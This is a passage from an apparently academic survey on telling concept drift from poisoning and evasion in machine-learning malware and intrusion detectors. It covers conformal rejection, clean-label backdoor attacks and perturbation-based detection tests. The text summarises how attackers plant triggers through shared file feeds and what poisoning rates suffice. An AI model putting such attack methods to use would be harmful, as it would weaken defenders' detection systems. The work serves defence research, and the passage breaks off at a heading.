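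A confidence of 0.99 means only that the app doesn't look like malware, and the credibility of 0.03 means that it doesn't look like a benign app either. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, takes this combination to mean that the sample matches none of the classes the classifier was trained on. If the p-values were 0.60 and 0.55 instead, credibility would be high and confidence only 0.45, because the app would resemble both classes.

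A classifier's probabilities can't show that a sample belongs to none of its known classes. Jordaney trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and tested it on an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned most of the Tracur samples to the Vundo family, with some probabilities above 0.5, but the p-values were close to zero for all seven families.

The result depends heavily on the non-conformity measure. In their main test, Barbero and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and treated samples as less conforming the closer they were to that boundary. An app far on the benign side therefore gets high credibility even if it resembles no benign app in the training data. So "unfamiliar" here means something closer to "hard to classify", whereas CADE measures distance from known samples.

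### Choosing how much to reject

The system rejects any sample whose credibility falls below the threshold set for its predicted class. In Transcend, the analyst sets either the minimum performance for accepted verdicts or the maximum share of samples the team is willing to investigate, and the system searches for the thresholds that do best on the other. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave accepted samples the highest F1 score while rejecting less than 15% of samples. Without such a limit, a system could score almost perfectly by accepting a few easy samples and rejecting everything else.

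The limit applies only to the calibration data, which come from the same period as the training data. As software drifts, more samples fall below the thresholds and the rejection rate climbs past the limit. Barbero and colleagues consider this the right behaviour and recommend treating a rising rate as a signal to retrain. A team with few reviewers can instead minimise rejections while requiring an F1 score of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. When the researchers tried this, rejections stayed below 10%, but the F1 score of accepted samples fell as the drift got worse.

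Conformal evaluation takes its p-values from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees how often its predictions include the right label. The guarantee requires new samples to follow the same distribution as the old ones and to belong to a known class. Malware breaks both assumptions, so conformal evaluation does without the guarantee. It instead treats low credibility as a sign that an assumption has failed, but it doesn't identify who or what caused the failure.

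### What rejection achieved on Android apps

In the original Android test, Jordaney trained a classifier on the Drebin collection and ran it on 9,000 newer apps from Marvin, half of them malicious. The classifier missed 2,890 of the 4,500 malicious apps. Transcend rejected 2,386 of those, along with 241 benign apps that the classifier labelled correctly, so about nine in ten rejections prevented an error. Jordaney then added the rejected apps to the training data with correct labels. The retrained classifier caught 94% of the malware in a fresh batch, compared with 36% in the first test.

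Barbero and colleagues argue that this test was too easy, because joining two separate collections creates a more abrupt shift than real software goes through. They instead used 259,235 Android apps from a single source, training on those from 2014 and testing on each month of the next four years. The table shows each method's F1 scores, summarised over the 48 months, and the processor time it needed for calibration.

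| Method | Processor time | No rejection | Accepted samples | Rejected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transcend | 1.9 years (estimate) | not run | not run | not run |
| Leaving out ten batches in turn | 46 hours | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| One calibration split | 11.5 hours | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ten splits with a majority vote | about 36 hours | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

The original is slow because it retrains the classifier once for every training sample, leaving that sample out each time. The fastest replacement sets aside part of the training data for calibration and trains once on the rest. The replacements seem to lose little accuracy. On a Windows malware dataset small enough to run the original on, the F1 score for accepted samples was 0.97 with the original and between 0.94 and 1.00 with the three replacements.

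Rejecting samples by the classifier's own probability worked much worse on the Android apps, with scores of 0.39 to 0.53 for accepted samples. Most of the improvement therefore came from the p-values.

The F1 scores of zero for rejected samples show only that the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware, because F1 doesn't count correctly labelled benign apps. They don't establish Barbero and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier would have got every rejected app wrong. Malware made up about a tenth of the dataset, while rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, nearly a fifth of the total. Many of the rejected apps must therefore have been benign, and the classifier may have labelled them correctly.

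CADE's better results against Transcend, described above, don't settle which approach is better. Barbero and colleagues object that the CADE comparison used an arbitrary non-conformity measure and left out Transcend's thresholds. The two systems also serve different purposes, since CADE ranks samples for labelling and Transcend selects which verdicts to accept.

Later work still uses rejection but changes how systems apply it. *DRMD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a malware detector that can reject a sample as soon as it arrives, with a fixed penalty for each rejection instead of a monthly quota. The rejected samples then go into retraining. *FIRCE* (2026) applies conformal evaluation to intrusion response, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) still uses Transcend for comparison.

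### The same two numbers for an update and an attack

The app in the example, with a credibility of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.99, could be a new messaging app built on a framework that barely existed when the team trained the detector. It could also be a banking trojan whose author altered it until the detector classified it as benign. If the two apps get the same non-conformity scores, they get the same p-values, and no threshold can separate them.

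The cause hardly matters to the decision to reject a sample. Withholding the verdict on the trojan prevents a missed detection. The verdict on the messaging app was right, so withholding it wastes a review, but a wasted review usually does less harm than an infection. Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, likewise treats drift and adversarial inputs as related results of deploying detectors where people are trying to evade them.

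The argument assumes that manipulation leaves a sample looking odd. Jordaney notes that malware authors often design samples to be indistinguishable from benign software, and that such samples tend to get high p-values for the wrong class. A trojan with a benign credibility of 0.40 would pass. An attacker can also attack the drift detector directly, as Yang, Lie and Papernot did with Transcendent.

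### Treating every cause as misalignment

Rejecting a sample leaves the model unchanged. In *A Framework for Drift Detection and Adaptation*, Lara-Gutierrez, Fernandez-Gago and Onieva (2025) present HDDAF, a network intrusion detection system that also repairs the model, again without regard to the cause. They argue that concept drift, feature drift (their term for changes in the inputs alone) and adversarial inputs all misalign the training data and the live data, and that one pipeline can handle all three.

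HDDAF compares the detector's average error rate in two consecutive windows of traffic. It signals drift when the difference exceeds

ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the range of the measured values, n is the number of samples in a window, and δ sets how strict the test is. With R = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁷, ε is about 0.09, so the error rate has to change by about nine percentage points. HDDAF then fine-tunes the model if the drift is mild and fully retrains it if severe. Unlike Transcend, HDDAF needs true labels to detect drift, because it monitors errors.

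A separate filter for poisoned data groups similar samples, picks out the ones that look suspicious and measures how adding each one affects the accuracy of a small reference model. It discards any that lower accuracy by more than a set margin.

On CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of labelled network traffic, HDDAF's F1 score averaged over the classes was above 99%. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues then simulated seven kinds of drift. HDDAF detected each within one to four batches of traffic, and its accuracy fell from close to 100% to between 94% and 98%. The filter removed up to 90% of the poisoned samples.

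Those results come from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset known to contain labelling errors, duplicated flows and other inconsistencies that can make detectors look better than they are. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues removed the duplicates and corrected a known fault in the port scan labels, but they acknowledge that the remaining errors could affect their results. The poisoning test was also fairly easy, because the poisoned samples carried random noise and wrong labels. The test doesn't show how the filter would handle clean-label poisoning.

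The most informative experiment removed parts of HDDAF while the traffic drifted and 10% of it was poisoned. Accuracy fell from 0.90 with the full system to 0.75 without the defence against poisoning, 0.68 without the modules that adapt to drift, and 0.51 without either. So neither part could replace the other. HDDAF handles drift and manipulation in one pipeline, but it still has to decide whether to learn from a sample or discard it, and it needs different components for each.

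That decision is hardest for unusual samples. Lara-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that filtering by negative impact also removes rare but important samples, which leaves the model less able to handle varied traffic. They address this by keeping samples that match a recognised group. This should protect rare examples of known behaviour, but the first samples of a new attack or a new legitimate service may not match any group yet. They also acknowledge that HDDAF doesn't distinguish benign from malicious drift and may flag legitimate service changes as threats. They suggest adding explanations of the drift to fix this, which would bring back the diagnosis that the unified view was meant to avoid.

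### Where the rejected samples go

The main objection to rejection is that it postpones a decision someone still has to make. Jordaney treats what to do with drifting samples as out of scope, but accepts that a team must eventually deal with them. Barbero and colleagues suggest human inspection or further automated analysis, and they count both the rejections and the labelling as burdens. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. That would cover the 26 or so daily rejections in their dataset but would be far too few for McAfee, which Jordaney says has a million files a day to analyse.

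Defenders of rejection can reply that a person can diagnose the cause after the verdict, using evidence the model never had, such as who published the app and what it does when it runs. Until then, the system can adjust its response to how uncertain the verdict is. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a detector for fake accounts. If the system accepts a verdict that an account is fake, the owner must prove their identity, but if it rejects the verdict, the owner only has to solve a CAPTCHA.

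Waiting is easiest when the system can hold the sample safely. An app store can keep a new app out of its catalogue for a day with little harm. A network intrusion detector often can't hold a live connection that long, so it has to either let the traffic through, which treats it as benign, or block it, which treats it as malicious.

The reply also depends on the reviewer asking about the cause, since a correct label alone is no defence against clean-label poisoning.

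## The case for treating an anomaly as hostile until cleared

A reviewer who correctly labels a planted app as benign still lets it into the training data, so to stop clean-label poisoning, the team needs a reason other than its label to hold the app back. One policy is to presume that every anomalous sample is part of an attack and quarantine it from the training data until an analyst rules that out. This is stricter than rejection, because a rejected sample usually goes into the next round of training once it has a label.

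The main argument for quarantine is that training on a poisoned app can do longer-lasting harm than wrongly quarantining a harmless one. The team can release a harmless app a week later, but a backdoor stays in the model until someone notices it, and the team may have no reason to look if the model's ordinary accuracy hasn't dropped.

### From a drift flag to a poisoned model

*Trident* (2026), which presents a malware detector built partly on language models, calls active learning the main technique for countering concept drift. In active learning, teams periodically label new samples and retrain the model on them. They often use a drift detector to pick the samples that look least like the training data.

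Attackers can supply such samples. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, point out that a good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and that harmless software is especially hard to cover because it is so varied. Security companies therefore acquire files from shared platforms where anyone can upload them. An attacker can choose what to upload but can't control the labels, which come from antivirus engines.

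*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can use drift detection to plant a backdoor. A drift detector measures how far a sample is from known data, and a deliberately altered sample can be as far away as a new legitimate app. If the detector flags the altered sample and the team adds it to the training data, the next model learns the attacker's pattern. Yudin and colleagues conclude that teams should retrain only on genuine drift and discard adversarial samples, which they try to identify by adding noise to a sample and measuring how much the model's output changes.

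Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this route in their 2026 experiments. Their defender examines the most drifted files from a month of data (500 in most tests), labels them all correctly and retrains on them. The attacker can contribute only harmless files with correct labels. Some attacks still succeeded, although the drift detector sometimes made them harder.

### What a small share of planted files can do

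In a 2021 security conference paper, Severi and colleagues showed that explanations can help an attacker plant a backdoor. SHAP values show both analysts and attackers which features a detector relies on. The planted files were harmless programs carrying the trigger. The researchers ran a sample of them in a sandbox and scanned them with two antivirus products, and none lost its benign label.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, tested a narrower backdoor, meant to work only for the attacker's own malware family. They reasoned that malware authors have little incentive to protect anyone else's malware. The table shows how much malware carrying the trigger evaded each poisoned detector, counting only samples that a clean detector would have caught. The first four rows are for the broad backdoor and the last two are for the narrow one.

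| Files | What the attacker could change | Poisoned share of training data | Malware that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | Any feature | 1% | More than 97% |
| Windows programs | Only features editable in real programs | 1% | 17–44% |
| PDF files | Only features editable in real files | 1.5% | 79% |
| Android apps | Only features editable in real apps | 2% | 57% |
| Android apps, one family | Any feature | 0.1% | 74–98% |
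| Android apps, one family | Only features editable in real apps | 0.1% | 79–93% |

The drop between the first two rows matters because a real attacker has to keep the program working. Both rows are for the decision-tree detector, and results for a neural network differed. In the weakest attack Severi and colleagues tried on Windows programs, the attacker could also use only a fifth of the training data and a substitute for the real model. The detector's accuracy on malware with the trigger fell by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40% at 4%.

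*Jigsaw Puzzle* needed far less poison, about 100 apps (0.1%) in a training set of about 100,000. In the main test, the backdoor let through more than 90% of the protected malware for six of the ten families, while the detector's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed within 0.003 of its original 0.926. Already knowing the family helped the defender little. Even with about two-thirds of a family's samples added to the training data, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malware, the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time in all three families tested.

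The narrow backdoor was also much harder to detect. Yang, Chen and colleagues used MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its AUC was 0.92 on the broad backdoor of Severi and colleagues, but between 0.51 and 0.56 on the narrow one, which is near chance. Some of that gap may come from the narrow backdoor's lower poisoning rate, since the broad one used 4%. But MNTD also had an AUC of 0.96 on a broad backdoor in the same Android data, so the narrower target probably explains much of the gap.

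Removing a backdoor after training also takes a lot of expert work. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tried an existing repair method on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. The method needs data that has been verified as clean. With a verified set equal to 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, but experts need a long time to verify that much traffic. A set of 1% was too small to stop the attack. If a team can neither find a backdoor reliably nor remove it easily, the best time to act is before the planted files enter the training data, by quarantining suspicious files.

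### Drift that someone has faked

An attacker may also want the model to adapt to a change that never happened. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) call this adversarial concept drift and describe two kinds of poisoning that cause it.

Instance-based poisoning uses individual samples with wrong labels or altered features. Korycki and Krawczyk don't expect these to set off a false drift alarm, but they can weaken or exaggerate the model's response to a real change. Concept-based poisoning uses a group of false samples that together resemble a new class or a new kind of behaviour. A filter for isolated outliers will miss the group, which can set off a drift alarm by itself.

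The damage can be worse during genuine drift. Suppose a new app framework is spreading and the detector needs to learn that the framework's function calls are harmless. If an attacker meanwhile adds training samples that pair those calls with malware, the detector receives contradictory evidence about the same features. It may adapt slowly or not at all, and the team could easily blame the framework.

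An attacker can benefit even when analysts recognise every false sample, because the analysts still spend time examining them. Barbero and colleagues cite a capacity of 80 labels a day for an average company, so an attacker who gets 40 convincing fakes a day into the queue uses up half of it. Quarantine has the same problem, since someone has to examine the samples it holds.

More recent work confirms that poisoning can change how often drift alarms go off, though the effect varies by classifier. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned a stream of traffic from connected devices and ran a standard drift detector on the output of several intrusion classifiers. For one classifier, the detector raised no alarms on clean data and 15 when they flipped 40% of the training labels. For another, it raised 13 in both cases. A sudden run of alarms is therefore weak evidence of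 an attack, and a normal number doesn't rule one out.

### A drift detector designed to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk also built a drift detector that limits how much a doubtful sample can influence it. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each sample together with its label and then rebuilds both. The error for one sample is

R = √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)²)

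Here x̃ᵢ is the rebuilt value of feature xᵢ. The value yₖ is 1 for the sample's labelled class and 0 for every other class, and ỹₖ is the probability the network gives to class k.

Suppose a malware sample has two features with values 1 and 0. The network rebuilds them as 0.8 and 0.1, and gives malware a probability of 0.9. The error is √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.26. If an attacker changes the label to benign and the network's outputs stay the same, the error rises to √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.29.

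The detector averages this error over small batches and follows its trend. It signals drift when the trend in one batch no longer helps forecast the trend in the next. Poisoned data could still distort the network as it learns, so Korycki and Krawczyk added two protections. One reduces the influence of extreme samples at each update. The other estimates the noise in each input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

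The experiments compared the new detector with five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, including two of network attacks. One set of tests flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of samples, and another inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. The new detector ranked first on every stream in both sets. The classifier it guided showed no sharp loss of accuracy even with a quarter of the labels flipped. With many false concepts, the classifiers guided by the other detectors did worse than random guessing.

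The ranking is easier to trust than the robustness scores behind it, because the accuracy curves support it. The paper's formula for the score measures a loss, so lower should be better, but in its tables higher is better.

The attacks were also fairly crude. They flipped labels at random and used standard data generators to produce false concepts, and nobody designed them to evade this detector. Yudin and colleagues note that the detector targets false adaptation, not backdoors. A planted app with a correct label may add little to the label part of the error, so the detector would have to catch it mainly by its features.

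### Where the attack can fail

Correct labels stop some poisoning attacks but not others, depending on what the attacker submits. If the attacker submits malware altered to look benign, the attack works only if the sample is mislabelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) varies the share of such samples that enter the training data as benign, and notes that when every label is correct, the procedure amounts to adversarial training, which teaches the model to recognise altered malware. The danger is greater in systems such as *ADAPT* (2025), which reduce the need for analysts by letting the model label new samples itself, because a sample that fools the model can also be mislabelled. Correct labelling does not stop clean-label poisoning, because that attack relies on samples whose labels are right.

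The attack that Severi and colleagues describe also requires the attacker to know which features the detector uses and to get files into a feed that the company trains on. It doesn't require access to the real model. A company that trains only on files from its own customers or suppliers would be harder to attack this way, though it would have fewer harmless programs to learn from.

The labelling budget is another obstacle. The 1% poisoning rate in the Windows tests came to 6,000 files. At 80 labels a day, analysts would need 75 days to approve them all, even if they examined nothing else. The broad backdoor therefore mainly threatens companies that take files in bulk with labels from antivirus engines. Analysts could label the 100 or so apps in *Jigsaw Puzzle* in two days, so an attack through a drift detector is more plausible for narrow backdoors.

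But those planted apps would first have to look strange enough for the drift detector to select them, and that would also get them quarantined. Severi and colleagues tested a filter that detects isolated samples among the most important features. In four of six tests, it removed all 6,000 planted files, along with 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones. In the other two, the planted files resembled ordinary software, and the filter caught only about 200 of them while removing roughly 9,000 to 13,000 harmless files.

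Quarantining anomalies would probably stop conspicuous poisoned files and miss the rest. A planted file that looks ordinary raises no flag and can still enter the training data through the bulk feed. The filter and a drift detector are different checks, so a file that passes one might fail the other, but treating anomalies as hostile offers no protection against a file that passes both.

### Suspicion also blocks the updates

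An obvious objection is that a detector has to learn from unfamiliar samples. Korycki and Krawczyk acknowledge that a model that treats every new distribution as corrupted can't adapt to new concepts. Jordaney's Android detector caught most malware only after retraining on the rejected apps, so a team that had kept all those apps in quarantine would have missed that improvement.

The 2024 defence by Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues lets a team treat samples labelled benign as suspect and still retrain. It groups those samples into clusters, assumes the largest is clean, and trains a model on that cluster and the known malware. It then adds the clusters the model fits best, retrains, and repeats until it has included 80% of the clusters. The rest stay out of the final training data.

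On botnet traffic, the defence reduced the main attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.45%, while the detector's F1 score ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. It does not need verified clean data, and it works on groups of samples, so analysts don't have to clear each one. More poisoned samples got past the defence when the attacker made them resemble ordinary traffic, but that version of the attack was also less effective.

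The discarded clusters are the ones the model fits worst, and they are likely to include new legitimate software. A drift detector would rank many of the same samples first for labelling. The researchers acknowledge that discarding whole clusters can make the model worse on uncommon samples. They also tried keeping the suspicious clusters but replacing their most important features with values from trusted samples. This raised the lower end of the F1 range from 0.86 to 0.91, but up to 11% of the attacks then succeeded. It also prevents the model from learning any new behaviour that appears in the replaced features.

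A quarantine that lets the detector keep learning needs a way to clear samples. Showing that a new messaging app is harmless isn't enough to clear it, because an app planted by an attacker is harmless too. Analysts would need other evidence, such as who uploaded the app, whether the same odd feature appears in other files from that source, or how the model behaves when the feature is removed.

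## The case for a test that separates drift from manipulation

Tracing who uploaded a file can take days, but a computer can check in seconds how a model behaves when some of the file's features change. Some researchers hope to use such checks to tell drift from manipulation. If drift and manipulation affect the model's output differently, a team can retrain on new software and discard planted samples instead of quarantining both.

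A trigger works only because one model has learned to respond to it, which fits Sethi and Kantardzic's observation that adversarial drift depends on the deployed classifier. If malware passes as benign because of a trigger, breaking the trigger should flip the verdict. With ordinary drift, such as a new messaging app, the verdict doesn't depend on a single pattern, so the same amount of interference should change the output less. Yudin and colleagues built their test on this idea and tried it on network traffic and Android apps.

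### Replacing features until the trigger breaks

The test starts with one sample and the features that matter most to the model, ranked by SHAP values. It replaces some of those features with values from a randomly chosen training sample and records the model's new output. It repeats this many times with different random samples, averages the outputs, and then does the same with more features replaced.

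The output it records is the malware logit, the raw score a neural network gives to the malware class before converting it into a probability. The measure is the absolute percent change in the mean logit:

change = |L̄ₘ − L₀| / |L₀| × 100%

L₀ is the logit of the unaltered sample, and L̄ₘ is the mean logit after replacing m features.

For example, suppose a malicious flow carrying a trigger has a malware logit of −4, so the model classifies it as benign. Three rounds of replacing 100 features give logits of 3, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4. The change is |4 − (−4)| / 4 = 200%. A flow from a new legitimate application also starts at −4, but its three rounds give −3, −2 and −1, with a mean of −2, so the change is 50%.

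Replacing too few features leaves the trigger in place, while replacing too many changes every sample's output a lot.

Dividing by the starting logit also exaggerates small changes when that logit is near zero. If the model is unsure about a new application and gives it a logit of −0.5, a move to 0.5 counts as a 200% change, the same as for the triggered flow, although the logit has moved by 1 instead of 8. Models are often unsure about unfamiliar samples, so the measure may make some drift look like poison.

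### Botnet traffic with one application held out

The first experiment used a detector for botnet traffic, the messages between infected computers and whoever controls them. The data covered four benign applications (Gmail, Skype, FaceTime and FTP file transfers) and four botnets. Yudin and colleagues turned the bytes of each session into a small greyscale image and trained an image-recognition network to label it benign or malicious.

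To simulate drift, they left one application or botnet out of training. They also poisoned the model by planting a trigger in 5% of the benign training samples, using the clean-label attacks of Severi and colleagues. Of the 12 models they trained, they kept the 8 in which the trigger worked more than 75% of the time.

In the clearest example, Gmail was left out of training. With 100 features replaced, the mean logit changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, about 150% for Gmail traffic, and 25% to 75% for traffic the model had trained on. These are averages over 50 samples, and the gap between samples with the trigger and the rest remained statistically significant when more features were replaced.

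When the researchers instead held out Tinba, the banking trojan from the CADE case study, poisoned samples still stood out, but Tinba's logits changed no more than those of familiar traffic. Yudin and colleagues suggest this is because Gmail traffic forms its own cluster, while Tinba traffic is scattered among the other classes. The replacement values may also have contributed, because they came from malicious traffic, and putting malicious values into a malicious flow is unlikely to change the model's classification.

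The test can still help a team choose what to retrain on, even though it failed to pick out Tinba. It only has to separate poison from everything else, because the team can use another detector to find drift.

Gmail is the more worrying case. The researchers scored each threshold by the share of poisoned samples it detected minus the highest false-positive rate for any clean class. The best thresholds were between about 140% and 160%, and unfamiliar Gmail traffic averaged about 150%. If individual Gmail samples were spread evenly around that average, a threshold of 150% would label half of them as poisoned. The averages can differ significantly even when many individual samples overlap, and the paper gives no error rate for its test.

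### Android apps from rare families

The second experiment used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016 and simulated drift with rare malware families, those with very few samples or only one. The Android detectors were at least 98% accurate on ordinary test apps but did little better than guessing on the held-out malware, whereas the botnet detectors had classified most of their held-out traffic correctly.

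Yudin and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training data and replaced up to 400 features at a time. As they replaced more features, the logits changed most for poisoned apps, second most for drifting apps, and much less for familiar apps.

The order is the same as with Gmail, but the evidence is harder to interpret. All the drifting apps were malware, so the researchers took the replacement values from benign apps, the reverse of what they had done for network traffic. A team examining an unfamiliar app doesn't know whether it is malware, and can't rely on a detector that is close to guessing to choose which values to use. The measure also doesn't show the direction of a change, so a large one could mean that the trigger broke and the malware logit rose, or that the benign values made the app look even more benign.

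The Android test also took a lot of computation, because it used 10,000 altered copies of each app for every number of features tried. Jordaney says McAfee receives a million files a day, and testing them all would take ten billion runs of the model for a single number of features. Testing only the 26 or so apps a day that Transcendent rejected would take 260,000 runs, which is manageable. But malware with an ordinary-looking trigger might never be rejected, so it would not be tested.

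### Detectors built for only one cause

The best argument for a separate test is that existing detectors do badly when drift and poisoning occur together. *DUBIOUS* (Yudin and Izmailov, 2023) detects backdoored inputs by altering a sample by different amounts and recording how the model responds, including its accuracy and mean logit. It compares this record, the sample's "signature", with those of known clean samples and rejects the sample if its signature is an outlier.

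On the botnet data, DUBIOUS caught 96% of poisoned samples but had an overall error rate of 32%, mostly because it labelled benign traffic as poisoned. On held-out Gmail traffic, the error rate rose to 72%. DUBIOUS was wrong about equally often on clean and poisoned samples there, so it must have missed most of the poisoned samples and raised false alarms.

The false alarms occur because DUBIOUS looks for responses unlike those of known clean samples, and an unfamiliar application can produce such a response without any trigger. The newer test looks specifically for a very large change in the logit. That is a better criterion, but without an error rate for the newer test, nobody can say how much more accurate it is.

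CADE has the opposite limitation: it detects drift but cannot recognise a trigger. When Yudin and colleagues trained it on the Android data, drifting and poisoned apps were scattered throughout its compressed space, so no distance threshold would separate them accurately. The evidence is a plot rather than a score, and the data were hard for CADE because many small families formed no clear clusters. Even with clear clusters, distance would show only how unfamiliar an app is.

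### Why a trigger can make a sample more stable

Earlier work on images found the opposite pattern. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blended each incoming image with a series of other images and checked how much the model's predictions varied. Predictions varied widely for clean images but hardly at all for images with a trigger, because the trigger still forced the same answer after blending. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall.

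The two results are compatible. STRIP leaves the trigger working, so the output stays unusually steady. The test by Yudin and colleagues is meant to break the trigger, so the output changes sharply. Their replacements probably hit the trigger often, because both the test and most of the attacks they studied use SHAP importance to select features. In the Gmail example, the large gap also appeared with 100 features replaced, and the trigger was 100 bytes long. A trigger placed in other features might survive the same replacements and make the sample look stable.

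*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, uses both effects. It covers an image one patch at a time, in random order, and tracks how a vision model's representation of the image changes. The representation changes gradually if the image is clean, but if it contains a trigger, the representation barely changes until enough of the trigger is covered, then jumps. The method groups the successive representations into clusters and flags the image if there is more than one cluster.

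A test for sudden jumps might help with cases like Gmail. It could pass an unfamiliar flow whose logit changed steadily until it reached 150%, even though that value is right at the existing test's threshold. The jump test still needs to be tried on security data, where changing a few features can also abruptly change a clean sample's verdict.

### A model that is already poisoned

Yudin and colleagues assume the worst case for the defender, in which the model already contains a backdoor. This makes the test useful for catching malware that exploits the backdoor, but limits what it can do about the first poisoned training set. Breaking the trigger should have no special effect on a model that has never learned it, so a planted app that arrives before the first poisoned retraining would probably look like any other unfamiliar app. Even after that retraining, the planted app is still benign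 without its trigger, so breaking the trigger may not change the model's verdict.

The test could still limit the damage from a backdoor that gets into the model. If several samples show the same sudden change when the same features are replaced, the team has reason to suspect the model and look for the planted files. But the test can't replace quarantine or other checks on new training data.

The range of attacks was also narrow. All the triggers came from the methods of Severi and colleagues, and 11 of the 12 models in the two experiments used two of their three ways of choosing trigger values. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) has since compared these with other choices on two collections of Windows programs. In its stronger attack setting, 98% to 99% of triggered malware got through with the two common choices, but a standard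 outlier filter found at least 99.7% of the planted samples. With one alternative, 79% of the malware got through on one collection and 99% on the other, while the filter found only 1% and 10% of the planted samples, respectively.

So a simple filter applied before training might have stopped most of the poison that Yudin and colleagues studied. A test of the model's behaviour is needed most for the triggers that the filter misses, but the researchers tested only one model with a trigger of the third kind. The test may still catch such triggers because it measures their effect on the verdict instead of how odd the sample looks. An attacker can make a trigger look ordinary, but it must still change the verdict to be useful.

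The drift was also artificial. Leaving out Gmail creates a new class suddenly, while real software often changes gradually and in many features at once. Drift might be easier to separate from manipulation when an application the model already knows is updated gradually, because the logit might change less than it did with Gmail. It could be harder when a new framework alters the most important features of many apps.

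No attacker in the experiments knew about the test or tried to defeat it. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), tests that alter inputs at run time can wrongly flag unusual but legitimate inputs and may fail against attackers who design triggers to withstand them. The survey recommends combining these tests with checks on the training data or the model itself.

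### Marks of evasion and of time

Evasion needs a different test, because a sample altered to fool a clean model contains no learned trigger that a test could break. In *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, He, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of evasion in the credibility and confidence scores that Transcendent already computes. They flagged an app only when both scores were low, which suggests that the app fits another class better than the predicted one.

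The messaging app in the earlier example had a credibility of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.99. Suppose an altered trojan has the same credibility but a p-value of 0.40 for malware, so its confidence is 0.60. The two apps match the benign class equally poorly, but the trojan still resembles malware.

The researchers altered malware until it evaded two Android detectors, producing between 392 and 600 evasive apps in each test. The best version of Transcendent caught nearly all of them. Genuine drift is again the difficulty, and He, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it will cause false positives. A new app that falls near the boundary between benign and malicious could easily get two low scores. The researchers suggest using the method soon after training, when there is less drift, and leave separating drift from evasion to future work.

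Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that time could help separate drift from attacks. They expect drift to become more common as data arrive, while attacks may come in bursts and usually make up a small share of the samples. A new framework should spread to more developers, whereas planted apps may stop appearing once the attacker has enough of them. Timing is weaker evidence when a legitimate program is rare, because it may never spread. Korycki and Krawczyk also point out that a pattern that looks adversarial today may later become valid data, so the team would need to revisit its decisions.

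### A drift detector that allows for an attacker

A team can also make the drift detector itself harder to fool. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, compress samples with a contrastive autoencoder, much as CADE does, but measure the distance to each class differently:

D = d_R + λ d_E

Here d_E is the straight-line distance from the sample to the centre of the class, and d_R is a geometric distance meant to capture how well the sample fits the class as a group. The weight λ is 0.1. Suppose an unaltered sample and one altered by an attacker are both at a straight-line distance of 2 from a class, but their geometric distances are 1 and 4. Their combined distances are then 1.2 and 4.2, so the detector can reject the altered sample, which it couldn't distinguish from the other by straight-line distance alone.

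Kuppa and Le-Khac tested the detector on network attacks and on a mixture of ordinary websites and domains used by hacking groups. With two classes of network traffic held out, its F1 score for finding drift was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for CADE. With four held out, the scores were 0.81 and 0.70. When an attacker had produced 20% of the test samples in each class, the detector remained stable, while competing detectors that had done about as well without an attack got much worse.

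Those scores measure whether the detector keeps finding drift under attack, not whether it correctly identifies which drifting samples are malicious. This matters because the system also accumulates drifting samples and automatically learns them as new classes once they pass a threshold. If an attacker's samples are consistent enough to form a group and close enough to real data to avoid rejection, the system could learn them as a new class. The attacker in these experiments knew the features and the distribution of the data, but not the defence.

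## Does an explanation show why it changed?

The four approaches differ on whether an abnormal explanation says anything about its cause. A team that presumes an attack treats the abnormality itself as a warning. A team that explains and retrains relies on an analyst to infer the cause from the features involved. Rejection doesn't require knowing whether the explanation reveals the cause. The perturbation test relies on how the model responds when features change, rather than on the explanation.

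Attributions may not show why a sample changed, because two samples with identical features get the same attributions from the same model, whatever their creators intended. But when a cause leaves traces in the features, attributions might make them easier to see. Attackers target a particular model, and attributions, unlike raw features, show which features that model relies on. If attacks mostly changed those features and ordinary updates changed the others, attributions would help to tell the two apart. Nugraha and Bauschert come closest to testing this, because they ran one explanation monitor, E2D2, on both benign and hostile changes.

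### How E2D2 scores a shift

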